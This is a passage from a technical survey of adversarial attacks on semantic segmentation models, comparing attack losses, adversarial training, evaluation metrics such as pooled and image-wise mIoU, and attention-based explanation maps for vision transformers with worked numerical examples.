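The results also allow a limited comparison between a transformer and a convolutional backbone. On ADE20K, the adversarially trained Segmenter (26 million parameters) and the UPerNet model (60 million) both kept about 55% accuracy under SEA at 4/255, but at 8/255 Segmenter kept 33.3% and UPerNet 26.4%. As an ImageNet classifier, the transformer backbone had been less robust than the convolutional one at 4/255, with 44.4% against 49.5%. This shows that a backbone's robustness as a classifier is a poor guide to the robustness of the segmentation model. The decoders and training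 optimisers also differed, so the results can't establish whether attention made Segmenter more robust.

### Comparing the losses on equal terms

Matyasko and colleagues published the broadest comparison in May 2026. They tested six losses on seven models at three budgets each, a total of 21 settings. Every attack ran APGD with the shrinking budget for 300 iterations. They ranked the attacks in each setting from 1 (most damaging) to 6, then averaged the ranks.

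| Attack | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |

TsallisPGD was the best or joint best attack in 16 settings by accuracy and 13 by mIoU. These counts don't show the size of its lead. The three settings below show how much the gaps between attacks vary. Each cell again gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU.

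| Attack | Cityscapes, PSPNet, undefended, 0.25/255 | VOC, UPerNet, adversarially trained, 12/255 | ADE20K, Segmenter ViT-S, adversarially trained, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% / 68.6% | 92.7% / 75.2% | 69.1% / 28.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 22.1% / 12.9% | 53.1% / 23.2% | 39.8% / 9.4% |
| SegPGD | 14.1% / 9.2% | 35.9% / 11.6% | 34.3% / 7.5% |
| CosPGD | 7.9% / 5.8% | 34.6% / 12.6% | 34.0% / 7.6% |
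| Jensen-Shannon | 9.0% / 6.5% | 38.4% / 15.2% | 34.4% / 7.7% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 6.5% / 5.0% | 31.5% / 10.1% | 36.0% / 8.5% |
| TsallisPGD | 7.2% / 5.6% | 30.7% / 9.7% | 34.0% / 7.6% |

On the undefended Cityscapes model, masked cross-entropy does best by both measures. On the VOC model, TsallisPGD does best, and cross-entropy makes the model look far more robust than it is. On the transformer, TsallisPGD ties with CosPGD, and SegPGD leaves a slightly lower mIoU than either. Masked cross-entropy is the weakest of the new losses there, although it is best or second best on the other two models.

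Small gaps between attacks probably mean little, because the same attack can differ by a point or more between two sets of results. Matyasko and colleagues also report results for fixed values of $q$, where $q = 1$ is ordinary cross-entropy. In those results, cross-entropy gives 52.4% accuracy for the VOC model at 12/255 instead of 53.1%, and 17.8% instead of 16.2% for an adversarially trained Cityscapes model at 1/255. Many of the differences among the top attacks are therefore too small to show which is stronger. The gap between cross-entropy and the other attacks is much larger in most settings, so replacing cross-entropy matters more than the choice of replacement.

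The comparison also omits SEA's balanced loss, the obvious alternative for lowering mIoU. In tests by Croce and colleagues, with the same number of iterations and the same optimiser, that loss alone reduced the VOC model's mIoU to 6.7% at 12/255 and the Segmenter's to 5.6% at 8/255. TsallisPGD reduced them to 9.7% and 7.6%. TsallisPGD therefore ranks first for mIoU only among attacks that weight pixels from all classes equally. The balanced loss is less effective at lowering accuracy, and at 4/255 it also lowered the VOC model's mIoU less than TsallisPGD did.

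The results for fixed $q$ explain why TsallisPGD varies $q$. The next table gives pixel accuracy for three adversarially trained models. "All combined" keeps the worst result for each image across several fixed values of $q$.

| Model and budget | $q=-3$ | $q=-2$ | $q=-1$ | $q=0$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=1$ | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, 0.25/255 | 63.6% | 63.2% | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.6% | 72.3% | 61.9% |
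| VOC, UPerNet, 12/255 | 32.3% | 31.6% | 31.5% | 34.2% | 38.5% | 52.4% | 27.2% |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 8/255 | 40.3% | 38.5% | 36.2% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 39.9% | 32.9% |

No fixed $q$ is best in every setting, and on the Segmenter the lowest $q$ does slightly worse than cross-entropy. The combination beats each individual value in all nine settings that Matyasko and colleagues tried, so different values must succeed on different images. It also beats the moving $q$ of TsallisPGD, which left 62.9%, 30.7% and 34.0% in these three settings, but it needs several times as many iterations. For a final evaluation, it is better to run several losses and keep the worst result. A single run with a moving $q$ makes more sense when the attacker only has enough compute for one run.

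### Transfer to unseen models

An attacker without a model's weights has to compute the changes to an image on a substitute model. Two recent attacks are designed to make these changes transfer better to the target model by avoiding details specific to the substitute.

Park, Park and Shin (2025), in *FSPGD*, noticed that segmentation networks give separate objects of one class, such as two cars, nearly identical internal features. They argue that ordinary attacks repeat the same pattern on every such object, and that this lack of variety hampers transfer. FSPGD ignores the output and changes the features of an intermediate layer with two losses. The external loss lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features at the same location. The internal loss finds pairs of locations that were very similar in the clean image and makes them less alike. The total is

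$$L = \lambda_t L_{\text{ex}} + (1 - \lambda_t) L_{\text{in}}, \qquad \lambda_t = t/T$$

so the attack first separates similar objects and later moves all features away from their clean values. Neither loss uses the true labels. Park and colleagues report better transfer than SegPGD and CosPGD on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, for both convolutional networks and transformers.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *SegTrans* that segmentation models use context. A model that recognises a rider can use this to correct its labels for the motorcycle underneath, which may undo part of the attack. SegTrans divides the image into a grid, keeps a random rectangle in each cell and blanks out the rest. It makes several such copies in each iteration and adds up their cross-entropy gradients, so the change to the image can't depend on one particular arrangement of the whole scene. They report that the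 success rate of transferred attacks across four convolutional models was on average 8.55% higher than with the best earlier method.

### EroSeg and adversarial training

Much of the same group then proposed a white-box attack intended mainly for adversarial training. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, describe EroSeg, which begins with the correct pixels the model is least sure of and gradually spreads to more confident ones. A correct pixel counts at step $t$ only if its highest class probability is below the threshold

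$$\tau_t = 1 - (1 - \tau_0)\, e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8, \quad \beta = 0.8$$

The threshold is 0.91 at the first step, 0.96 at the second and 0.98 at the third. After five steps it exceeds 0.996, so nearly every correct pixel counts and EroSeg is close to masked cross-entropy. The remaining difference is EroSeg's weighting, which is 0.7 for objects and 0.3 for the background. This should help lower mIoU on Pascal VOC, where 20 of the 21 classes are objects.

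EroSeg reduced the mIoU of undefended VOC models to below 3% in ten iterations at 8/255. It beat PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, a 2025 attack that concentrates on object regions and their boundaries. Song and colleagues did not compare it with masked cross-entropy, SEA or TsallisPGD, so it's unclear whether EroSeg's gradual threshold improves on a simple mask.

They also trained models on images from each attack. With seven attack steps in training, a DeepLabV3 trained on EroSeg images kept an mIoU of 39.9% on VOC under 10 steps of PGD, while one trained on PGD images kept 38.0%. Under 20 steps, these scores fell to 26.6% and 25.1%. Since doubling the steps lowered both scores by about 13 points, the test attack had clearly not converged, and a stronger one could remove the small difference between the models.

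It is doubtful that a better attack loss makes better training images. Gu and colleagues reported that training with SegPGD gave more robust models than training with PGD. On Cityscapes, a PSPNet trained with three attack steps had an mIoU under 100 steps of PGD of 13.0% if trained with SegPGD and 4.0% if trained with PGD. With seven training steps, the figures were 23.1% and 22.8%. But when Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on two models and two datasets, the SegPGD-trained model had a lower mIoU than the PGD-trained one under 20 steps of PGD in seven of eight cases.

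Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. The backbone's initialization mattered far more. A UPerNet model trained on VOC for 50 epochs with two attack steps kept 2.6% pixel accuracy at 4/255 when its backbone came from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and 86.7% when it came from an adversarially trained classifier.

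## What pixel accuracy and mIoU show and hide

An example image has 10,000 pixels, of which 200 show an object and the rest are background. Before any attack, a model labels all of them correctly. One attack makes the model label the whole image as background. A second leaves the object's pixels correctly labelled but makes the model label 2,000 background pixels as object. A milder version of the second attack adds only 200 false object pixels, in a ring around the object. The table gives the scores for all three results. Mean class accuracy, which the Pascal VOC contest used in 2007, is the share of correct pixels in each class, averaged over the classes.

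| Effect of the attack | Pixel accuracy | Mean class accuracy | Object IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object erased | 98% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 false object pixels | 80% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 200 false object pixels | 98% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Pixel accuracy counts every wrong pixel equally, so it rates the 2,000 false pixels as ten times as bad as erasing the object, and it gives the same score to erasing the object and drawing it slightly too large. mIoU rates erasing the object and the 2,000 false pixels as almost equally bad. Mean class accuracy rates erasing the object as by far the worst of the three errors.

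Which attack did more harm depends on what the output is used for. If the object is a pedestrian and a car plans its path from the labels, the erasure endangers the pedestrian, while the false pixels might make the car brake unnecessarily, putting its passengers and the traffic behind at risk. If the object is a tumour, the erasure could leave a patient untreated, but the false pixels make the tumour look eleven times as large, which would badly mislead a doctor tracking its size. Neither measure covers every kind of harm. A map of footpaths, for example, has to show which paths connect, and a gap of a few pixels can break a connection without noticeably lowering either score.

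Pixel accuracy is the right measure for an attacker who wants as many errors as possible. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (Qu, Li and Wang, 2023) defines the attacker's goal this way, as maximizing the number of wrong pixels. An attacker who wants to hide one kind of object needs a different measure. On Cityscapes, mIoU is an average over 19 classes, so erasing every pedestrian in the test set can lower it by at most 1/19, or 5.3 points, through the pedestrian class itself. The classes that replace the pedestrians lose a little too. Reporting only mIoU would make this attack look weak.

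### Pooled and image-wise mIoU

Experimenters can average IoU over a test set in two ways. The usual pooled score adds up each class's pixel counts over all images before dividing. The image-wise score divides first and then averages. With $C$ classes, $N$ images, and $TP_{cn}$, $FP_{cn}$ and $FN_{cn}$ as the true positive, false positive and false negative counts for class $c$ in image $n$, it is

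$$\text{image-wise mIoU} = \frac{1}{NC} \sum_{n} \sum_{c} \frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn} + FP_{cn} + FN_{cn}}$$

Suppose two images each contain one object of the same class, one of 200 pixels and the other of 5,000. If an attack erases the small object and the model still labels the large one perfectly, the pooled IoU for that class is 5,000/5,200, or 0.96, and the image-wise average is 0.5. If the attack erases the large object instead, the pooled IoU falls to 0.04, but the image-wise average is still 0.5. The pooled score gives most weight to large objects, while the image-wise score weights each image equally.

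*Revisiting evaluation metrics for semantic segmentation* also criticises the pooled score for favouring large objects, and proposes finer-grained versions of mIoU and worst-case scores. Averaging by image solves only part of the problem. If both objects are in the same image, such as a nearby pedestrian and a distant one, losing the distant one leaves an IoU of 0.96 with either method. Detecting this loss requires a score for each object.

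When an experimenter runs several attacks and keeps the worst result, the image-wise score is easier to minimize. It is an average over images, so picking the lowest mIoU for each image gives the lowest average those attacks can produce. For the pooled score this method is only approximate, so the ensemble attack SEA searches across the whole test set instead. Halmosi and colleagues pick the lowest image-wise result for both scores, so a better search might lower their pooled figures slightly.

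### Training on half clean and half attacked images

The choice of measure matters most when the attack is strong enough, and for several years attacks were too weak. In *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) trained segmentation models on batches of half clean and half attacked images to keep performance on clean images high. Their full method, DDC-AT, also adds a temporary branch to the network for clean pixels whose labels an attack can change. These pixels move back to the main branch as they become more stable, and the temporary branch is dropped after training.

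On Pascal VOC, a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT had a mIoU of 76.0% on clean images and 33.8% under a six-step attack with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Half-and-half training without the extra branch gave 74.3% and 27.9%, and ordinary training gave 76.9% and 5.4%. Xu and colleagues also tried 10 and 20 steps. The scores changed by no more than 2.5 points, which they took as a sign that the attack had converged.

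Halmosi and Jelasity tested their published Cityscapes models at the same budget with up to 120 steps and some new attacks. One of these, CIRA, ignores the labels and pushes the backbone's output in a random direction. CIRA+ also raises the cross-entropy. Halmosi and Jelasity also trained models only on attacked images. All the models are PSPNets, and the table gives their mIoU.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps | Worst attack per image |
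|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Half PGD images | 69.0% | 25.8% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Half attacked images, DDC-AT | 71.7% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 10.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All PGD images | 42.5% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 35.1% | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| All CIRA+ images | 54.9% | 18.4% | 11.0% | 25.7% | 12.3% | 9.6% |

The half-trained models look like the most robust of the five under six steps of PGD, and increasing to 120 steps does not change that order. Under CIRA+, however, they perform almost as badly as the undefended model.

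Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that half-and-half training masks the gradients that PGD relies on. They point out that the model trained entirely on PGD images was less robust to PGD than the model trained on them only half the time, which is hard to explain if both had useful gradients. They did not test this hypothesis.

In their 2024 study, Halmosi and colleagues extended the test to 22 adversarially trained models, two datasets and ten attacks, all at 8/255:

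- Two attacks replace PGD's sign steps with the Adam optimiser for 200 iterations. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other makes the logits less similar to the true labels.
- Four attacks come from an early version of SEA, with 300 iterations for each loss.
- Four are attacks that look for the smallest successful change: ALMA prox, PDPGD, and Dense Adversary Generation with two step sizes. If the change exceeds the budget, it is scaled down to fit.

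Running all ten attacks on every image and keeping the most damaging result worked better than using any single attack. On one half-trained VOC model, the best single attack left 2.75% pixel accuracy, and the combination left 0.51%.

That 0.51% was the highest accuracy of any of the twelve half-trained models, and none had an mIoU above 0.12% with either averaging method. The table shows some of the results, with the clean score first and the score under attack second. UPerNet-T is the adversarially trained model with a ConvNeXt-T backbone that Croce, Singh and Hein published.

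| Dataset, model and training | Pixel accuracy | Pooled mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, PSPNet, ordinary | 91.9% / 0.0% | 68.9% / 0.0% | 70.7% / 0.0% |
| VOC, PSPNet, half attacked, DDC-AT | 91.4% / 0.0% | 67.5% / 0.0% | 69.3% / 0.0% |
| VOC, PSPNet, all SegPGD images | 79.1% / 46.2% | 23.3% / 5.9% | 36.1% / 13.3% |
| VOC, UPerNet-T, all PGD images | 92.8% / 71.8% | 72.1% / 32.8% | 74.1% / 13.2% |
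| Cityscapes, PSPNet, half SegPGD images | 91.8% / 0.0% | 59.7% / 0.0% | 47.3% / 0.0% |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, all SegPGD images | 83.3% / 69.8% | 31.2% / 20.3% | 32.4% / 22.7% |

In tests to find the smallest successful change, the half-trained models withstood changes of up to about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for undefended models. Both values are smaller than one 8-bit level, so Halmosi and colleagues consider the difference insignificant in practice. Some of the other models kept some robustness up to about 16/255.

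The evidence against half-and-half training is strong for PSPNet and DeepLabv3, since the PGD-trained models of each architecture differ mainly in the share of training images that were attacked. Halmosi and colleagues used the published DDC-AT models, but they trained new SegPGD models with the original code because Gu and colleagues had not released theirs.

PSPNet lost about half its clean mIoU on Cityscapes when it was trained only on attacked images. UPerNet-T lost almost nothing on clean images, but it had a different architecture, more attack steps in training and a backbone that was already robust, so the share of attacked images can't explain the difference.

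### High accuracy and lost objects

Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation set, so a model that labelled every pixel as background would have 74% accuracy under any attack. UPerNet-T has the highest accuracy of the VOC models under the ten attacks, at 71.8%. The defended models in Qu and colleagues have 22% and 41% accuracy on VOC at an ℓ2 budget of 10, compared with 95% on clean images.

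Pooled mIoU is much more informative in this case. The constant prediction has an IoU of 0.74 for background and zero for the other 20 classes, so its mIoU is 0.74/21, or 3.5%. UPerNet-T's 32.8% is over nine times as high, which shows that it still recognises many objects. The PSPNet trained on SegPGD images scores only 5.9%.

The image-wise score works less well here. In an image with one object class and 74% background, predicting background everywhere scores about 37% if the average includes only those two classes. This is close to the 36.1% that the SegPGD-trained PSPNet gets on clean VOC images, and that model does label most pixels as background. It gets 79.1% of all pixels right on clean images, but only 38.5% of object pixels. Under attack, its accuracy on object pixels drops to 9.1%, while UPerNet-T still gets 53.0% of them right.

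However, these two models are almost equally robust by image-wise mIoU, at 13.3% and 13.2%. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that UPerNet-T has learned to protect large objects by giving up robustness on small ones, which would lower the image-wise score much more than the pooled one. In the two attacked photographs of birds they show as an illustration, the small birds disappear completely from the predicted labels, while most of the large bird remains.

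The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure errors by object size, and some of their figures suggest another cause. Two of the ten attacks barely affected UPerNet-T, leaving 92.4% pixel accuracy and a pooled mIoU of 69.1%. Yet under the same two attacks, its image-wise mIoU fell from 74.1% on clean images to 20.0%. Lost objects can't account for such a fall, because if an image has one object class and the model loses the object but keeps the background, the image's mean IoU is still about 45%.

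A likely reason is the treatment of classes that are absent from an image. For a class that appears in neither the label nor the prediction, the IoU is 0/0, so the experimenter has to choose a rule. Suppose a model labels the background and one object almost perfectly but gives three stray background pixels to three other classes. In a 10,000-pixel image, accuracy is 99.97%. The image's mIoU depends on the rule:

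| Classes in the average | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Only those in the true label | 1.00 |
| Those in the label or the prediction | 0.40 |
| All 21, with a score of 1 for a class absent from both | 0.86 |

Under the middle rule, a few stray pixels lower the score more than erasing the object does. If Halmosi and colleagues used a rule of this kind, part of the gap between UPerNet-T's pooled and image-wise scores comes from stray pixels rather than lost objects. The drop in accuracy on object pixels, from 86.4% to 53.0%, is stronger evidence that the attacks remove objects, but it does not show how large those objects are. Sorting the objects by size and counting how many survive would show that.

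### Pixels, image sizes and baselines

Leaving out certain pixels can move accuracy and mIoU in opposite directions. When Halmosi and colleagues ignored all pixels whose true label was background, UPerNet-T's accuracy under attack fell from 71.8% to 53.0%, but its pooled mIoU rose from 32.8% to 43.1%. Accuracy fell because the ignored pixels were the easiest to classify. The IoU of each object class rose because background pixels misclassified as that object no longer counted against it.

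Scoring also needs a rule for unlabelled pixels. If 1,000 of 10,000 pixels have no label and the model gets 8,100 of the others right, its accuracy is 90%, or 81% if the software counts unlabelled pixels as errors. The code in DagsHub's *segmentation metrics* leaves them out of pixel accuracy. Its function for the Dice score, a close relative of IoU, also lets the user set the score for an absent class, which is zero by default. Users who never check such settings may get very different results from different software. The attack should follow the same rule as the score, because raising the loss on pixels excluded from the score uses up part of the budget.

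Resizing, cropping and averaging also affect the result. Croce et al. resized VOC images to 512 × 512 and attacked only a central crop of 473 × 473 pixels. Xu et al. and Gu et al. attacked overlapping tiles and averaged the predictions where the tiles overlapped, which improves the predicted labels. For clean images only, they also averaged each prediction with one from a mirrored copy. This raises the clean score but not the score under attack, so the attack appears more damaging than it was.

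Halmosi and colleagues attacked the whole image and did no averaging. Their clean mIoU for the undefended PSPNet was 68.9% on VOC and 66.3% on Cityscapes, where Xu and colleagues had reported 76.9% and 74.6%. The procedure alone therefore changed the scores by about eight points, more than many claimed improvements in robustness. Halmosi and colleagues reproduced the published values by following the original procedures, some of which they could find only in the code. They also describe their own procedure inconsistently, scaling the longer side of each VOC image to 512 pixels in the main text and the shorter side in the supplement. For a 500 × 375 photograph, scaling the shorter side gives 1.8 times as many pixels.

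The drop from clean to attacked performance is hard to interpret without both scores. In the tests by Halmosi and Jelasity, the PSPNet trained on PGD images fell by 32.3 points and the one trained on CIRA+ images fell by 45.3. The two models scored within 0.6 points of each other under attack, and the CIRA+ model's drop was larger mainly because it scored 12.4 points higher on clean images.

### What a report needs to state

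Two segmentation results are comparable only if they used the same procedure, or if readers can work out how the differences affect the scores. A report should therefore state:

- the test images, their size when attacked, and any cropping, tiling or averaging, with the same procedure for clean and attacked images
- the budget with its norm and pixel scale, the attack losses, the number of steps and restarts, and the score used to pick the worst result for each image
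- which pixels and classes count, both in the attack loss and in the score, including the treatment of background and unlabelled pixels
- whether mIoU is pooled or image-wise, and how absent classes enter the average
- the clean score of the same model, and the score of a constant prediction
- the share of attacked images in training, if the model was adversarially trained
- IoU for each class, and the spread of scores across images

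If missing certain objects, such as pedestrians, matters, the evaluation should also count how many of them the model misses. *What's Outside the Intersection* (Bernhard, 2024) offers a toolkit for breaking down segmentation errors in more detail than IoU allows, and found systematic differences between types of architecture. The toolkit was designed for general model analysis, but applying it to both clean and attacked images would show which kinds of error an attack adds.

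## Explanation maps from attention and how their stability is scored

An explanation map gives each region of an image a score for how much it mattered to a model's decision. For a ViT-B/16 classifier, the map usually starts as one score for each of the 196 patches, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. A map can help a developer check whether a classifier recognises a boat by the boat itself or by the water around it. Some papers on PGD report how much an attack changes these maps as well as how much it lowers accuracy.

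### Five kinds of map

The simplest map, raw attention, comes from the last attention layer. A patch's score is the attention weight from the class token to that patch, usually averaged over the heads. But by the last layer, a patch's token no longer describes only that patch, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other patches.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured this problem in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, using a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The class token's attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

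They proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. A transformer layer adds the output of attention to its input, so if $W_l$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads, the tokens change roughly from $V$ to $V + W_l V = (W_l + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Rollout rescales this matrix so that its rows sum to one, then multiplies the layers together with later ones on the left:

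$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The map is the class token's row of the product. For example, a model might have two layers and three tokens, ordered as the class token, patch $a$ and patch $b$.

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

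$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.10 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.55 & 0.40 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of $A_2 A_1$ is

$$0.6\,(0.80, 0.10, 0.10) + 0.3\,(0.05, 0.55, 0.40) + 0.1\,(0.05, 0.05, 0.90) = (0.50, 0.23, 0.27)$$

Raw attention gives patch $a$ a score of 0.6 and patch $b$ a score of 0.2. Rollout scores $b$ slightly higher than $a$, because 80% of $a$'s attention in the first layer was on $b$.

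In the verb model, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. In a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, where Abnar and Zuidema used input gradients as the reference, it raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13. They advise caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. (They also list the residual connections, but rollout represents those with the identity matrix.) Rollout also has no negative weights, so evidence against a class can raise a patch's score. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing how attention passes information along, not how the tokens change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial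 Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout as showing a transformer's information routes more directly than gradient-based methods do.

GradCAM uses the gradient of a chosen class's score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. The method weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero. A ViT needs a different stack. Its final patch tokens won't do, because only the class token reaches the classifier and the gradient at every other token is zero. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) use the class token's attention weights in the last layer, which form one map per head. If $a^h_i$ is the weight on patch $i$ in head $h$, $n$ the number of patches and $z_c$ the logit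 of class $c$, the score of patch $i$ is

$$m_i = \max\Big\{0,\; \sum_h \alpha_h\, a^h_i\Big\}, \qquad \alpha_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a^h_j}$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of one class and passes it back through the network, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

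$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{k} x_{k} w_{ki}}\, R_i$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to an output of 10, they receive 60% and 40% of the output's relevance. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied LRP to transformers for text, but stopped before the input because it needed scores only for the heads. Chefer and colleagues use "partial LRP" for a map that stops at the last attention layer.

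Two parts of a transformer cause problems for LRP. In a residual connection, the two branches may contribute 101 and −100 to a sum of 1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. In attention, the network multiplies one matrix by another, and applying the rule to both factors doubles the total relevance. Splitting the relevance equally between the factors keeps the total fixed, but the result then depends on the order of the calculation. You et al. illustrate this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. Calculating it as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while calculating it as $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6.

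The transformer attribution of Chefer and colleagues combines relevance, gradients and rollout. They rescale the relevance in residual connections and matrix products so that the total stays constant and neither branch can explode. For each layer $l$, they multiply the relevance $R_l$ of the attention weights, entry by entry, by the gradient $\nabla W_l$ of the class score with respect to those weights. They keep only the positive values, average over heads and add the identity:

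$$\bar{A}_l = I + \text{mean}_h\big(\nabla W_l \odot R_l\big)^+$$

Multiplying these matrices in the same order as in rollout gives the map, again in the class token's row.

Raw attention and rollout don't use a class score, so each method gives an image the same map for every class. GradCAM and transformer attribution give different maps for different classes. LRP starts from a class score, but its maps barely changed with the class in experiments by Chefer and colleagues.

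If an attack changes the predicted label from "cat" to "dog", software that always computes the map for the predicted class will produce a "cat" map for the clean image and a "dog" map for the attacked one. These maps could differ even if the image had stayed the same. Computing both maps for one fixed class removes this effect.

### Agreement with an object mask

One way to score a map is to treat it as a rough outline of the object. The usual test set is ImageNet-segmentation, which has 4,276 ImageNet photographs from 445 classes, with human-drawn masks separating the object from the background. The experimenter enlarges the map to the size of the image, marks every pixel above the map's mean as foreground, and computes pixel accuracy and mIoU against the mask. The mIoU averages the IoU of only two classes, foreground and background.

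Mean average precision (mAP) needs no threshold. It ranks the pixels from highest to lowest score and, at each object pixel, computes the share of pixels so far that belong to the object. The average of these shares is the image's average precision, and mAP is the mean over images.

Suppose four patches have scores of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and the object covers the first two. The mean is 0.25, so only the first patch counts as foreground. The second is missed because the first patch's high score raises the mean above 0.20. Pixel accuracy is therefore 75%, and mIoU is the average of 1/2 and 2/3, or 58%. Average precision doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is 100% because both object patches rank above the others.

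These scores are for maps from a classifier, which was trained to predict one label per image, not to outline objects. A map with an mIoU of 62% doesn't make the classifier as good at segmentation as a PSPNet with a similar score on Pascal VOC, which has to separate 21 classes. A low score also doesn't mean the classifier labels images badly. The patch grid limits the score too, because its 196 values can't follow a fine outline.

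### Pixel-removal tests

A pixel-removal test checks whether the classifier depends on the pixels that the map ranks highly. The experimenter masks pixels in order of their score and measures accuracy after each step. Chefer and colleagues mask from 10% to 90% of the pixels and report the area under the accuracy curve. The area should be small when the most relevant pixels are masked first (positive perturbation), because accuracy should fall quickly, and large when the least relevant are masked first (negative perturbation). Despite the name, neither version is an adversarial attack.

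The score depends on whether the area under the accuracy curve is normalized. If accuracy is 70%, 40% and 10% after removing 10%, 50% and 90% of the pixels, the area under straight lines between these points is 32%. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.8, gives 40%. Some tests track the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the most relevant pixels first.

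Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on clean images with an ordinary ViT-B. The last two columns give the area under the curve.

| Map | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 67.8% | 46.4% | 80.2% | 24.0% | 45.6% |
| Rollout | 73.5% | 55.4% | 84.8% | 20.1% | 53.1% |
| GradCAM | 64.4% | 40.8% | 71.6% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
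| LRP | 51.1% | 32.9% | 55.7% | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| Partial LRP | 76.3% | 57.9% | 84.7% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Transformer attribution | 79.7% | 62.0% | 86.0% | 17.0% | 54.2% |

LRP did little better than chance on either kind of test. A random map that marks half the pixels as foreground has an accuracy of 50%, and its mIoU is about 32% if the object covers 30% of the image. In the removal test, a random order gives the same area in both directions, and LRP's two areas differ by only 1.6 points.

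*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removes all 196 patches one at a time and measures faithfulness as the difference between the two areas. On ImageNet, the difference is 0.34 for LRP and 0.27 for rollout, the reverse of their order in the table. The two papers presumably ran different versions of LRP, so the name alone isn't enough to tell which map was used.

Mask agreement and pixel removal can also rank maps differently. Partial LRP has a higher mIoU with the masks than rollout, but rollout has a larger difference between its removal areas, 33 points compared with 31.

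### Top-k overlap and rank correlation

To measure how much an attack changes a map, experimenters compare the map of the clean image, $m$, with that of the attacked image, $m'$. If $T_k(m)$ is the set of the $k$ patches with the highest scores, the top-k overlap is

$$V_k(m, m') = \frac{|T_k(m) \cap T_k(m')|}{k}$$

Spearman's rank correlation uses all $n$ patches. If $d_i$ is the change in the rank of patch $i$ and there are no ties, then

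$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A value of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it has reversed. In this example, the map has six patches.

| Patch | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.09 | 5 |

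Patches 1, 2 and 3 rank highest before the attack, and patches 1, 3 and 4 afterwards, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3. The top-1 overlap is zero. The squared rank changes add up to 12, so $\rho = 1 - 72/210 = 0.66$.

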